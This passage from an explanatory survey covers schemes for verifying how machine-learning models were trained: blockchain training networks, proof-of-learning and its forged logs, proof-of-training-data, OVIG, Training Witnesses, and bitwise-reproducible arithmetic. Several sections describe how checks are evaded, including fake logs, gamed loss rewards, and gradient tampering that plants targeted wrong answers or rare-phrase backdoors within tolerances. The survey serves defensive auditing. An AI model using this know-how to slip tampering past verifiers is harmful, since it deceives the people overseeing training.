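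This block is tied to a declared task, unlike one mined with matrix multiplication. The whole network has confirmed that these starting weights, dataset and seed produce those new weights. Since the seed depends on a recent block, the stage cannot have been run before that block existed. This is strong evidence for the second claim, but only for one stage. Cao and colleagues state that a block remains valid even if the miner faked every other stage of the run, so the starting weights could be random numbers or a downloaded model.

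In the simulation by Cao and colleagues, a run has about 1,000 stages, each with a one in 10,000 chance of winning a block, so about nine runs in ten would finish without winning one. The evidence for those runs comes from a committee of five verifiers, who each check a few stages. This evidence again depends on the assumption that the miner wants to make a profit. Cao and colleagues prove that honest training pays best if the fine for cheating is at least 1/(2^a − 1) of the task's reward, where a is the number of stages checked. With five stages, the fine can be as low as 3%. Small fines are convenient for miners, who have to deposit the money in advance, but they would hardly deter someone with a lot to gain from a false record.

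Having everyone rerun the winning stage also slows the network. In the simulation, a new block appears about every 17 stages, and most miners spend the equivalent of about four stages checking it. An attacker can skip the checking, so by Cao and colleagues' formula, an attacker with about 43% of the computing power could overtake the honest miners, instead of the usual 50%. At the best setting the researchers found, 87% of the computation went into new training. These figures come from a simulation that did no actual training, and their example for converting it to real time is a 10-megabyte model that recognizes handwritten digits.

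Some recent work uses inference instead of training. In *Proof-of-Machine-Learning-Inference* (Wong, Ciampi and Sarkar, 2026), miners answer users' questions with a public model and attach a cryptographic proof that each answer is correct. A block mined this way is evidence that somebody used the model, but not of how it was trained.

### Paying for a lower loss

*Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2025) describes Gauntlet, which runs on Bittensor, a blockchain where people earn tokens for various kinds of AI work. Anyone can register as a peer (a worker) without approval and with any hardware. The network measures whether a peer's update improves the shared model and pays accordingly. It does not check that the peer followed a set procedure.

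At the start of each training round, every peer has the same copy of the model, and the protocol assigns each peer its own portion of the data. The peer trains on its own machines and calculates the total change to the weights. It compresses this change and uploads it to an ordinary cloud storage account during a short window at the end of the round. The peer has already posted the account's read key to the blockchain, so anyone can download the file.

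A validator, which has deposited tokens, then starts with checks that take little compute. It checks whether the file arrived on time and in the right format, and compares a few of the peer's weights with its own to see whether the peer has fallen behind. Each failed check cuts part of the peer's score by a quarter.

The main test is more expensive, so the validator applies it to only a few peers per round, five in the first live run. It measures the model's error, or loss, on a random sample of data, applies a scaled-down version of the peer's update, and measures the loss again:

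score = loss before − loss after.

The toy model has a weight of 1, and the validator tests it on worker A's example, where the squared error is 16. Without the scaling, A's honest update moves the weight to 2.6 and lowers the error to 0.64, for a score of 15.36. Worker B did no work and sent a zero, which scores 0, so the validator catches B without redoing B's calculation.

However, a copy of A's update would also score 15.36, and copying is easy because peers upload their files where everybody can read them. Peers are assigned data so that copying can be detected. A model usually improves more on text that it has just trained on than on other text, so the validator measures the improvement once on the peer's assigned data and once on random data. It records +1 if the assigned data shows the bigger gain and −1 if it doesn't. The running average of these marks should rise above zero for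 an honest peer but stay around zero for a copier, because the copied update wasn't trained on the copier's assigned data.

The size of an improvement varies a lot from round to round, even when a peer does the same thing every time. Lidin and colleagues therefore rank the tested peers by improvement and feed only the ranking into a rating system designed for multiplayer games. They multiply each peer's rating by its running average from the data test, which leaves a copier with a score near zero however good the copied updates are. The validator posts the resulting shares to the blockchain, which pays out tokens in proportion. Higher scores earn disproportionately more, to encourage somebody with ten chips to enter one strong peer instead of ten weak ones.

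The validator also picks the top peers (15 in the first run), and everyone averages those peers' updates with equal weight and applies the result. Bittensor combines the payment scores of several validators, but the list of top peers came from the single validator with the largest deposit, so participants had to trust it to choose fairly.

### What a lower loss leaves open

A drop in loss on fresh data is evidence that an update is useful, and the validator can measure it with a small fraction of the work that went into the update. But it is poor evidence of how the peer produced the update. In the toy model, a peer who already knew that the right weight was 3 could submit a change of +2, which would reduce the error from 16 to 0 without any training in that round.

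The equivalent in a real network would be a peer who has private access to a stronger model and nudges the shared weights towards imitating it. The test with assigned data makes this harder, but the peer could add a little honest training on the assigned portion. Adding such training might also work for a peer who copies most of an update from a neighbour. The network would have no record of the compute behind the stronger model.

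Measuring loss on ordinary text would also do little to detect sabotage, because an update could improve the model in general and still train it to misbehave when the input contains a rare phrase that the validator never tests. Lidin and colleagues concede that their mechanism may miss some malicious behaviour.

The score also doesn't measure how much compute went into an update. The first run trained a model of 1.2 billion parameters over 20,000 rounds. The standard script had each peer process about 400,000 tokens per round. Peers could process more if their hardware allowed, and Gauntlet rewarded them for it. In simulations, a peer that used 800,000 tokens clearly outranked one that used 400,000. During the first half of the live run, the model learned faster than one trained conventionally on the standard amount of data, probably because peers were processing extra data or tuning their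 settings. Lidin and colleagues, who designed and ran the network, could not measure how much data each peer used and put the total at 100 to 200 billion tokens. By C = 6ND, the run took between 7 × 10^20 and 1.4 × 10^21 FLOP.

### Covenant-72B

The method has since worked on a much larger scale. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, March 2026) describes a language model with 72 billion parameters that peers on Bittensor trained over the internet on about 1.1 trillion tokens. It was the largest run of its kind at the time, and it was open to anyone with at least eight Nvidia B200 chips, which were among the most powerful then on sale. At least 70 different peers took part over the run. On average, about 24 were submitting updates at any time, and Gauntlet selected about 17 of them per round.

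Each peer trained alone for 20 minutes, taking 30 steps, before sharing its update. The peers sent only the largest changes and rounded them heavily, which shrank the updates more than 146-fold. Exchanging them took 70 seconds per round over ordinary internet connections, so the chips spent about 94% of their time computing.

Lidin and colleagues compared the result with three other models. Two of them, LLM360 K2 and Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, are of similar size and were trained conventionally in data centres. The third, INTELLECT-1, was trained earlier over the internet, with only approved participants allowed to take part. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

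| | Covenant-72B | LLM360 K2 | LLaMA-2-70B | INTELLECT-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 72 billion | 65 billion | 70 billion | 10 billion |
| Training tokens | 1.1 trillion | 1.4 trillion | 2 trillion | 1 trillion |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 67.1 | 65.5 | 65.6 | 32.7 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 56.8 | 53.8 | 57.4 | 44.8 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 80.6 | 82.9 | 84.3 | 70.3 |
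| WinoGrande (working out what a word refers to) | 75.9 | 76.4 | 80.4 | 63.3 |

Covenant-72B is competitive with the two data-centre models, although it was trained on less text than either. The comparison isn't controlled, because the models differ in their data and training recipes. LLaMA-2-70B also dates from 2023, so the scores are far below those of today's leading models. Still, the results show that a network of strangers can train a decent large model while checking only whether their updates improve it.

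### The compute behind Covenant-72B

From the declared figures, the run took

C = 6 × (7.2 × 10^10) × (1.1 × 10^12) ≈ 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP.

This is about a twentieth of the European threshold of 10^25, and an eightieth of what Llama 3.1 took.

The blockchain confirms very little of this. Anyone can check the number of parameters without the chain, by downloading the published weights and counting them. The chain records the peers' registrations, their storage keys, the validators' scores and the time of each entry. The data, weights and updates are stored elsewhere. Unless someone also posts a hash of each update to the chain, a peer could later replace the file in its storage account without leaving any trace on the chain. Without those hashes, even the first claim, that the ledger holds this update unaltered, would be true only of the scores.

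The token count is the weakest input because it is calculated from the declared settings. In each round a peer takes 30 steps, each on 192 texts of 2,048 tokens, or 11.8 million tokens in total. At 17 selected peers per round, 1.1 trillion tokens would take about 5,500 rounds. An outsider could compare that with the number of rounds in the records and count the peers whose updates the validator selected, but nobody confirmed that any peer processed 11.8 million tokens in any round.

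The figure is physically plausible. Processing that many tokens takes about 5 × 10^18 FLOP, so a peer with eight chips would need each chip to sustain around 5 × 10^14 operations per second to finish in 20 minutes. That is roughly a quarter of a B200's rated speed, which is believable for a real run. However, some peers had more than eight chips and might have done more than the standard amount.

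The compute total also depends on which work is counted. On average, seven of the 24 active peers had their updates rejected in each round. If they all did the full work, and if the 1.1 trillion tokens cover only the selected updates, the network used over 40% more compute than the formula gives. A regulator might reasonably leave that out, since the rejected work never reached the model. Leaving out the last phase is harder to justify. In that phase, Lidin and colleagues trained the model outside the network on another 14.8 billion tokens to turn it into a chatbot. This added only a little over 1% to the compute, and they reported it, but the network's records would look the same if they had not reported it or if the phase had been a hundred times longer.

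### Whether the buyer needs to know

Lidin and colleagues, who designed Gauntlet, argue in a 2025 paper that verifying an exact computation is too narrow a goal. A peer that deviates from the prescribed procedure may be improving on it, for example by using more data than required or choosing better settings, and an exact check would reject its work. Paying for results gives peers a reason to find such improvements. On this view, the network does not need to know how a useful update was produced.

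This is mostly right for the network's own purposes, and Covenant-72B is good evidence for it. The exception is sabotage, where the history of an update could matter a great deal to whoever uses the model. A regulator, however, asks about the history itself, such as whether a run passed 10^25 FLOP or started from somebody else's model, and neither depends on how good the result is. If the peers trained more efficiently, the result would, if anything, be less informative about the compute, because the same drop in loss would take fewer operations.

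*Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* (Quinque, Aboudib and colleagues, 2025) describes another Bittensor project, which pays miners for the work itself. It splits one model across many miners, so each holds only some of the layers and passes its results to the next. A central coordinator assigns the layers and decides when the miners combine their weights. Validators pick a miner at random, without telling it, and rerun part of its training. A miner that passes this check earns a fixed amount for every backward pass (the part of a training step that computes the gradient) it completed while under observation.

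IOTA's records therefore come closer to a measure of compute than Gauntlet's, since they count units of work that somebody has rerun. IOTA's miners have to follow the procedure and cannot improve on it, a drawback that Lidin and colleagues warn about and Quinque and colleagues accept. IOTA also relies on a coordinator that sees everything, so the blockchain is mainly used to pay people.

The validators compare their results with the miner's using cosine similarity, which measures whether two lists of numbers point in the same direction and equals 1 when they do. This allows for small rounding differences between machines, but it ignores the size of the numbers. The lists (−16, −4) and (−8, −2) have a similarity of exactly 1, so a validator that relied on this measure alone would accept a gradient half as large as it should be. The validator also has to decide how far below 1 an honest miner's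 similarity might fall.

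## Replaying sampled steps within a tolerance

The central problem in proof-of-learning, a scheme based on a log of checkpoints, is also how far an honest machine's result may drift. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposed that the owner of a stolen model could use the log to prove ownership, because a thief would have the final weights but no record of the training that produced them. It also proposed that a company that hires other people's machines for training could use the log to check that they did the work. Later replay schemes build on this design, although its main security claim turned out to be wrong.

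### The log and the checks

During training, the developer saves the weights to a log every k steps. The log also lists the examples in each batch, a hash of those examples, and settings such as the learning rate. The developer encrypts the log so that only the verifier can read it, and signs it. The developer can also post the signature to a public ledger so that nobody else can later claim to have had the log first.

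The verifier begins with the starting weights. If the model was trained from scratch, these should be random numbers drawn from a known distribution, and the verifier can use a standard statistical test to check whether the logged weights look as if they were. In Jia and colleagues' experiments, one image-recognition model failed this test after an average of seven training steps and another after a single step, when both were barely better than guessing. If the developer started from an existing model instead, that model needs its own log. This requirement is a sensible way to address the worry that the starting weights conceal a month of earlier training, but the longer the chain of logs, the more likely an honest developer is to fail. If an honest log passes 99% of the time, a chain of ten passes only about 90% of the time.

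Next, the verifier loads a logged checkpoint, trains for k steps on the logged data and compares the result with the next checkpoint. Doing this for the whole log would take as much computation as the original run, so Jia and colleagues had the verifier check only the Q largest weight changes in each epoch (one pass through the data). Steps in genuine training tend to be small, so a log whose weights jump from one model to an unrelated one would contain one unusually large change. In their tests, checking the largest change in each epoch was enough to find such a jump. The same number of random checks, 200 out of 78,000 steps, would have had only a 1 in 390 chance of finding it.

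### The distance threshold

To allow for rounding differences, the verifier accepts a step if the distance between the replayed and logged weights is below a threshold, δ. It calculates the distance by subtracting one set of weights from the other, squaring the differences, adding them up and taking the square root. For the toy model, suppose the logged value is 2.6, the replayed value is 2.6001 and δ is 0.01. The distance is 0.0001, so the step passes. A logged value of 1.9 would be about 0.7 away and would fail.

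The threshold has to be larger than the differences between honest machines' results, but much smaller than the distance between two unrelated models trained separately from different random starts.

Jia and colleagues compared replay error with the distance between unrelated models, using two small image-recognition models, ResNet-20 and ResNet-50, each trained for 200 epochs of 390 steps. When they replayed ResNet-20 one step at a time, the largest error was about 0.1% of the distance between unrelated models. When they reran the whole training from the same starting weights, with the same data in the same order, the error grew to about 96% of that distance because tiny rounding differences compounded. A verifier therefore has to check the training from one checkpoint to the next, rather than rerun all of it and compare only the final weights.

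The training software's "deterministic" mode reduced the error for ResNet-20 only to about 57%, slowed training, and lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point. It made no difference for ResNet-50.

Keeping the stretches between checkpoints short takes a lot of storage. A thousand checkpoints of Llama 3.1's weights would take up 810 terabytes. Jia and colleagues found that one checkpoint per epoch, which many developers save anyway, still kept the error well below the distance between unrelated models. But with so few checkpoints, replaying one stretch from each epoch means repeating the entire run, so checking only part of each epoch requires more frequent checkpoints.

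### Why faking a log turned out to be cheap

Jia and colleagues argued that faking a log would take at least as much computation as training the model. A forger who has only the final weights has to invent a plausible training history. Working back one step requires at least one gradient calculation, which takes about as much computation as a forward step. The researchers tried several forging strategies and found none that both passed verification and took less computation than training. They had no proof, however, and stated their central claim as a conjecture.

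Within the year, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning*, reported false logs that passed verification and took significantly less computation to produce than training. Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022) re-examined the scheme in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*. Their team included all seven designers of proof-of-learning, which makes its findings more convincing. They found that the earlier attacks either did not work or depended on settings that a careful verifier would avoid, but they agreed that the scheme could be fooled. Their own false logs took much less computation to make, and one kind passed even when the verifier replayed every step.

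The fixed threshold was one cause, because the noise in honest training varies with the hardware, the settings and the stage of the run. A δ loose enough to accept every honest step is too loose for some steps and leaves room for invalid ones. Fang and colleagues proved that a tightest threshold exists for each step, but nobody knows how to calculate it. They also tried scaling the threshold to the size of the weight change. This stopped every attack known at the time, but new attacks might still get past it.

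Checking the steps with the largest changes also failed. The rule relies on the other steps being valid whenever those are, and someone who knows the rule can influence which steps the verifier checks. Fixing it would require a small set of steps whose correctness guarantees that all the others are correct, and nobody knows how to find such a set.

Another assumption, which is unproven but has survived so far, is that knowing the final weights doesn't help anyone produce a log in which every step is valid. It is false in the toy model, where the error has a single lowest point, at a weight of 3. Training ends up there from any start, so a thief could easily produce a genuine log that ends at the stolen weight. Large networks, however, have many low points. When Fang and colleagues trained ResNet-20 repeatedly with different random starts and data orders, the finished models were about 71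 units apart on average, while each was only about 55 units from zero. They tried several ways of steering valid training steps towards one particular set of weights, and none worked.

Whether a low-compute route exists depends on how the error varies across all possible weights and how training moves through them. Existing theory can't determine this, so Fang and colleagues hold that a provably secure version won't be possible until optimization in deep learning is better understood. Meanwhile, they recommend relying more on cryptography, with commitments to all of the data and a timestamp on the log.

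Even an unbroken proof-of-learning scheme would not be enough for a regulator, because it guards against people who want credit for training without doing the computation. A developer who trained on forbidden data has already done one full training run, and might be willing to do another to hide the first.

### The chance of catching a false step

If a cheat can exploit any fixed rule for choosing steps, the natural alternative is to choose them at random after the developer has committed to the log. The chance of success is then easy to work out. Let p be the share of false steps and s the number of checks. One random check misses with probability 1 − p, and all s checks miss with probability (1 − p)^s. The chance of catching at least one false step is therefore

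1 − (1 − p)^s.

Checking 300 sampled steps catches at least one false step about 95% of the time if 1% of the steps are false, but only about 0.03% of the time if one step in a million is false.

| Share of steps that are false | 30 checks | 300 checks | 3,000 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 96% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 26% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 3% | 26% | 95% |
| One in a million | 0.003% | 0.03% | 0.3% |

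If a fraction p of the steps are false, a verifier needs about 3/p random checks for a 95% chance of catching at least one. This number hardly depends on the length of the run, which makes sampling attractive for long runs. If 1% of the steps in a million-step run are false, 300 single-step checks are enough, and they repeat only 0.03% of the work. But if only one step is false, the verifier would have to replay 950,000 steps for the same chance of finding it.

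Sampling therefore works well against people who skip work to save money. To save a tenth of the computation, a worker has to fake about a tenth of the steps, and 30 random checks will nearly always catch at least one of them. Sampling works less well against sabotage, because the damage need not grow with the number of false steps. If 300 random checks find nothing, that is good evidence that the developer did at least 99% of the declared steps correctly, but almost no evidence against tampering with a single step.

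The formula also requires the verifier to recognise every false step it replays. If the tolerance is so loose that half of them pass, 300 checks catch a run with 1% false steps only 78% of the time. If a tight tolerance wrongly rejects one honest step in a thousand, 26% of honest runs will fail at least one of 300 checks. The verifier could allow a failure or two, but that would also help cheats. So a good tolerance matters at least as much as a large number of checks.

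### Proof-of-training-data

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) introduces proof-of-training-data, which has a harder goal than proof-of-learning. It is meant to let a verifier confirm which data produced a model, even if the developer is willing to spend more on deception than on the original training.

The developer hands over the data, the training code and the checkpoints. Replay remains available for suspicious stretches, but Choi and colleagues add a much cheaper test that a verifier can run on every stretch. It uses the fact that a model does unusually well on text it has only just seen. They define the memorization of a text as

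average loss on held-out texts − loss on this text,

where the held-out texts are ones the model never trained on. If the average is 3.0 and the loss on a particular text is 2.8, its memorization is 0.2. On average, this figure peaks at the first checkpoint after the model trains on the text, then fades. An invented checkpoint, or one from training on other data, should lack the peak. Choi and colleagues found the pattern in GPT-2 Small and in models from the Pythia family, and it became clearer as the models got larger.

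The test can also estimate how much of the declared data the developer skipped. The verifier measures how much memorization of each text changes between two checkpoints, then sets a threshold that a tenth of the held-out texts fall below. Few texts that the model trained on should fall below this threshold. Texts that the developer listed but skipped behave like held-out ones, so about a tenth of them will. If 4% of the listed texts fall below the threshold, the developer skipped at most about 40% of them (4% divided by 10%). This is an upper limit because some texts fall below the threshold even after honest training.

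A developer might also choose starting weights or a data order that make a false training history pass verification. Statistical tests on the starting weights are too loose to rule this out. Choi and colleagues therefore have the developer commit in advance to a random seed that determines both. The verifier can then regenerate the starting weights from the seed and confirm that they contain no undeclared earlier training.

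The checks can add as little as 1.3% to the original run's computation, and they caught all the attacks on proof-of-learning known at the time. But Choi and colleagues describe them as heuristics without a proof of security, and acknowledge that an efficient check will almost certainly miss a change to a few data points.

A bigger weakness of the memorization method is that a model can show all the right peaks for the declared data and still have trained on undeclared data. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, found that the method could not reliably detect added text. This case may matter most to a regulator, because a developer with something to hide is more likely to leave data off the list than to list data it never used.

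The developer must also trust the verifier with the data, weights and code, which few companies would hand over willingly. Reuel and colleagues point out that the protocol also doesn't suit training where the data is not fully known beforehand. That excludes reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at a task.

### OVIG: a tolerance measured on real hardware

*OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) returns to replay and addresses the tolerance. Its protocol is for a customer who pays an outside provider to adapt an existing model. Before the work starts, the customer or a representative runs a short piece of the declared training on different kinds of chips and measures how much the gradients differ. Su and colleagues used ten kinds, nine from Nvidia and one from AMD.

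They record these differences as a profile that lists the median difference, the 90th percentile, and so on up to the largest. A single distance can hide a large change to a few weights among millions of tiny changes, but a profile shows it at the top end. They compare gradients instead of weights because the optimizer can shrink a deviation before it reaches the weights. For normal use, they multiply the whole profile by three as a safety margin.

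The provider trains the model, saves checkpoints at regular intervals and posts a Merkle root of them to a blockchain. A random value from a later block then determines which stretches of training a committee will replay. Each committee member retrains the stretch, then uses the same batch to compute one gradient at its own end point and one at the provider's. The member rejects the stretch if the differences between the two gradients exceed the tolerance profile at any percentile.

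Su and colleagues tested four ways of cutting corners or tampering: leaving out a tenth of each batch, reusing an old gradient, calculating at lower precision than declared, and altering the input data. For each of four models, they altered 200 of 1,000 stretches of training. The check caught every altered stretch and rejected no honest ones. When they checked single steps, the false gradients were typically at least 700 times the limit.

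In a more demanding test, the provider knew the limit and pushed the model towards chosen wrong answers as hard as the check allowed. With no check, this changed 86% of the targeted answers of Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter language model. The memorization test did not change that figure, as might be expected of a test designed to show what data a model has seen. A distance threshold like the one in proof-of-learning worked only when the checkpoints were close together.

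| Steps between checkpoints | 1 | 10 | 100 | 400 | 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted answers changed despite a distance threshold | 0% | 5% | 13% | 31% | 100% |
| Targeted answers changed despite OVIG | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Ordinary quality tests would not have revealed this kind of tampering. In a separate experiment on an image model, Su and colleagues changed all ten answers they targeted, while overall accuracy fell only from 93.14% to 93.06%.

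Saving a checkpoint every 2,000 steps instead of every step cuts the storage for a million-step run from about 90 terabytes to about 46 gigabytes. Auditing 5% of the intervals between checkpoints added 14.3% to the computation. These figures are for adapting about 25 million of Qwen3-4B's weights. The same 501 checkpoints for all of Llama 3.1's weights would take up about 400 terabytes, so full-scale training would still be hard to check this way.

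The sampling formula still applies. A million training steps divide into 500 stretches of 2,000, and a 5% audit checks 25 of them. If a tenth of the stretches are false, the audit will catch the provider about 93% of the time. If only one is false, the audit will miss it 95% of the time. The perfect detection rates in the tests apply only to stretches that the committee checks.

False alarms are rare but could add up over an audit. Su and colleagues took limits measured under one set of conditions and applied them to training with different data, text lengths, layers or chips. The limits wrongly rejected 0.055% of honest stretches on average and 1.1% in the worst case, a change of dataset. At the worst-case rate, about 24% of honest providers would fail an audit of 25 stretches, so the limits should be measured on the declared data wherever possible.

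OVIG requires most of the committee to be honest, as well as whoever measures the tolerance, since an inflated profile would let almost any deviation pass. The provider must make the evidence available, with no protection for private data. The protocol covers only deviations that show up in the gradients, not attacks on the optimizer's stored averages. It also relies on a deposit to make cheating unprofitable, which, as with the mining schemes, offers little protection if the provider has an outside reason to cheat. Within those limits, the tests provide good evidence that a measured profile is a much better tolerance than a single distance.

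### Training Witnesses: checking during the run

All these schemes require somebody to store checkpoints and send them to a verifier. Liu and Sharma avoid most of that by replaying steps on the trainer's own machines during training. They mainly want readers of research papers to be able to trust claims about how a model was trained.

A program running beside the training takes a short fingerprint of the weights, the optimizer's averages and the data before every step, and fingerprints the weights and averages again afterward. It signs each step's record, which includes the hash of the previous record. The fingerprint after one step must match the fingerprint before the next, so nobody can swap the weights in between without being detected. Once a record is fixed, a number derived from its hash determines whether the program will replay that step. In the tests, it replayed about 1% of steps.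 The replay runs on the same machines as the original step, so it doesn't have to allow for differences between kinds of chip.

Fingerprinting billions of weights at every step would normally be slow. Liu and Sharma speed it up by first combining the weights into a smaller set of numbers. For example, two weights of 5 and 10 can be combined as 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 10 = 11. If somebody changes only the first weight to 6, the result becomes 11.6, which reveals the change. To keep the result at 11, they would have to change both weights together, for example to 5.8 and 9.4. With millions of weights and many such combinations, they would have to change a large number of weights to keep the fingerprint the same, which makes the change easier to catch when the program replays a step and compares a randomly chosen weight.

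Liu and Sharma tested the system on language models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. It increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11% for the largest model, which was trained on two Nvidia H100 chips. The system almost always detected substituted, added and removed training text in amounts that earlier research suggests are enough to corrupt a model. It also detected every attempt to modify a finished 100-million-parameter model while preserving its fingerprint.

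In these tests, the altered text was spread evenly over the run, which makes it easier for the system to detect. Each false step has a 1% chance of being replayed, so the chance of catching at least one of k false steps is 1 − 0.99^k. This is 95% for 300 false steps, but only about 10% for ten and 1% for one. A cheat can't keep restarting until the random choices turn out well, because the verifier registers each attempt and counts an abandoned one as a failure.

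The verifier doesn't need the training data or much computation, and can process the record as it arrives. The record also contains hashes of short passages of the training text, so anyone who has a particular text, such as the questions in a standard test, can check whether the model trained on it. This check finds only exact matches, so it would miss a paraphrase.

All of this depends on the program that makes the records. It runs on a computer that the trainer controls, and it holds the keys that make a record valid. Liu and Sharma protect it by scrambling its code so that the keys are hard to extract. They assume that the trainer cannot imitate the program, extract its code, or alter it without invalidating the record. If that assumption fails, the trainer can sign a valid record of a run that never happened, and neither the fingerprints nor the sampling will detect it.

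This may be good enough for a research leaderboard, where few people would spend months taking a program apart to win. A company with billions of dollars at stake might make that effort, and a government is even more likely to. Liu and Sharma prove a limit on the chance that a false record passes, but only for a stronger arrangement, in which the program produces a cryptographic proof that it ran as written. They chose the scrambled version because it is faster, and the figure of 1.19 applies only to that version.

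## Exact replay and settling disputes

Any tolerance leaves room for some false steps. If training were bitwise reproducible, meaning that honest machines always produced the same result to the last bit, a verifier could compare hashes instead. Ordinary training software does not provide this, so even honest runs can differ, and the software that does provide it is much slower.

### Why honest machines disagree

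Computers store fractional numbers with a fixed number of digits and round after each operation. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds from left to right, it gets 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,008 rounds to 1,010.

Real computers keep more digits, but the order of addition can still change the total. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a technical post from the AI company Thinking Machines, describes eight numbers whose true sum is zero. Adding them in 10,000 random orders gave 102 different totals.

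A large matrix multiplication contains millions of long sums. A graphics chip may split each one across many cores and then combine the partial sums, while an ordinary processor adds from one end to the other. Two models of graphics chip can also split the same sum differently, because they have different numbers of cores and amounts of fast memory.

Thinking Machines found that cores finishing in an unpredictable order, a common explanation, usually isn't why language models' results differ between runs. The main exception is in calculating the gradients for attention, the part of the model that relates tokens to one another, so training is more likely to be affected than answering questions. Repeating one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on the same chip gave identical bits every time. But one row of a product came out differently when the chip calculated it alone than when it calculated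 it in a batch of 2,048, because the software split the sums differently.

A machine can repeat its own results exactly even when they differ from another machine's. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, call repeatability on one machine "determinism" and reserve "reproducibility" for agreement across different hardware. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, trained an image-recognition model on three kinds of Nvidia chip with the same software, random seed and deterministic settings. Repeated runs on one kind of chip matched exactly, but across the three kinds, accuracy ranged from 89.9% to 90.7% and the models gave different predictions.

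Besides addition order, results can differ because of how chips calculate a × b + c. A chip can round after the multiplication and again after the addition, or use a "fused" instruction that rounds only once, at the end. Take 1.23 × 1.23 − 1.51 with three significant digits. The exact product is 1.5129, so rounding it first gives 1.51 and a final answer of 0, while a fused instruction gives 0.0029. The program that translates code into chip instructions determines which method is used, and the method varies between chips.

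Chips also differ in how they handle numbers extremely close to zero (below about 10^−38 in the common 32-bit format). Apple's graphics chips replace them with zero, while Nvidia's chips and ordinary processors keep them by default. Averages can differ too. To average three numbers, an ordinary processor divides their sum by 3, while Nvidia's software multiplies it by a rounded value of 1/3. If the sum is 2 and values are rounded to three digits, the first method gives 0.667 and the second gives 0.666.

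Training also needs random numbers, for example to set the starting weights, and the same seed can produce different numbers on different hardware. Srivastava and colleagues compared five kinds of Nvidia chip and found that all five generated the same numbers from the same seed only when generating up to 40,960 at a time. At 40,961, the oldest chip's output began to differ from that of the others.

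Finally, a cluster has to add up gradients from all its machines. With standard communication software, the order of addition depends on the number of machines and the connections between them, and a single computer replaying the step later has no such connections. The number of machines usually also affects the order in which the run reads its data.

### RepOps

RepOps is a library of arithmetic routines from Gensyn, a company building a network for training models on strangers' computers. It fixes the choices that would otherwise depend on the hardware and software. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) described a version for single chips, and Donaghy and colleagues extended the method to a cluster.

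| Cause of disagreement | Fix |
|---|---|
| Order of addition within a chip | Add in one fixed order on all hardware |
| Fused multiply-add | Always round after the multiplication and again after the addition |
| Numbers very close to zero | Replace them with zero everywhere |
| Averages | Always multiply by a reciprocal calculated in advance |
| Random numbers | Calculate each one directly from the seed and its position in the sequence |
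| Order of the data | Define one sequence of text from the seed, then deal it out to however many machines there are |
| Addition across machines | Always pair the machines' gradients in the same way |

Exact replay can use only arithmetic that every chip supports. Apple's chips discard tiny numbers, for example, so all other chips must discard them too, even though they could keep them.

RepOps fixes the order of addition only within each entry of a matrix product. Each entry is a separate sum, so the chip can still calculate many entries at once. In tests by Arun and colleagues with 32-bit numbers, fixing the order made large matrix multiplications about 35% slower than Nvidia's routines on one chip and 60–70% slower on another. Training a language model with a billion parameters took 67% longer on an A100 and 374% longer on a smaller T4.

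Whole-number arithmetic avoids the problem, since 1,000 + 4 + 4 is 1,008 in any order. Karim (2026), in *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic*, used it to split a language model with 106 billion parameters across three machines and got the same output hash as on a single machine. The method covers answering questions but not training, although Gensyn also uses whole numbers for much of the arithmetic in its training run.

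### Copying the trainer's rounding

Srivastava and colleagues control the rounding rather than the order of addition. The trainer calculates at higher precision than the finished model needs, such as 64 bits for a 32-bit model, and rounds after each layer. Differences between chips begin in the last digits, so rounding usually removes them.

Rounding fails to make the two runs match when a value lies near the midpoint between two rounded values. Suppose the trainer and auditor both round to two decimal places, and the trainer's chip computes 2.34501 while the auditor's computes 2.34499. The trainer rounds up to 2.35 and the auditor rounds down to 2.34, so the runs diverge from there. To prevent this, the trainer logs which way it rounded, and the auditor rounds the same way.

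An auditor who copied every rounding direction from the trainer would introduce new errors. Suppose the trainer computes 2.34001 and the auditor computes 2.33999. Both should round to 2.34, but the trainer gets there by rounding down, and an auditor who also rounded down would get 2.33. So the trainer logs a direction only when a value is far enough from the nearest rounded value, and marks the rest "ignore".

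In the tests, this gave identical results for every pairing of three kinds of chip, both for training an image model with 23 million parameters and for adapting GPT-2, a language model with 117 million. The trainer took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual, and the auditor 1.3 to 1.7 times.

The main drawback is the size of the log. The auditor needed only about 20 to 25 corrections per step, but the trainer can't tell in advance which ones, so it records an entry for every value. For GPT-2, the compressed log grew by at least 18 megabytes per step, and each step covered only 512 tokens. Most steps in Gensyn's run covered 4.7 million tokens. At the same rate per token, the log would grow by about 166 gigabytes per step, even for a model as small as GPT-2.

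Arun and colleagues add that differences between chips are not guaranteed to stay within the extra digits. Calculating with extra digits also loses much of the speed advantage of low-precision formats.

A dishonest trainer who knows which chip the auditor has could also choose log entries to its own advantage. The auditor accepts values near a midpoint rounded in either direction, so 20 such values in a step allow 2^20, or about a million, slightly different results. Srivastava and colleagues argue that the trainer could not use this to insert a backdoor of its choice, because it would still have to use the declared data and procedure. The choice of chip moved the final weights by only about 1.1 units, compared with 133 for a different data order, but they leave a full analysis to future work.

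### Narrowing a dispute to one operation

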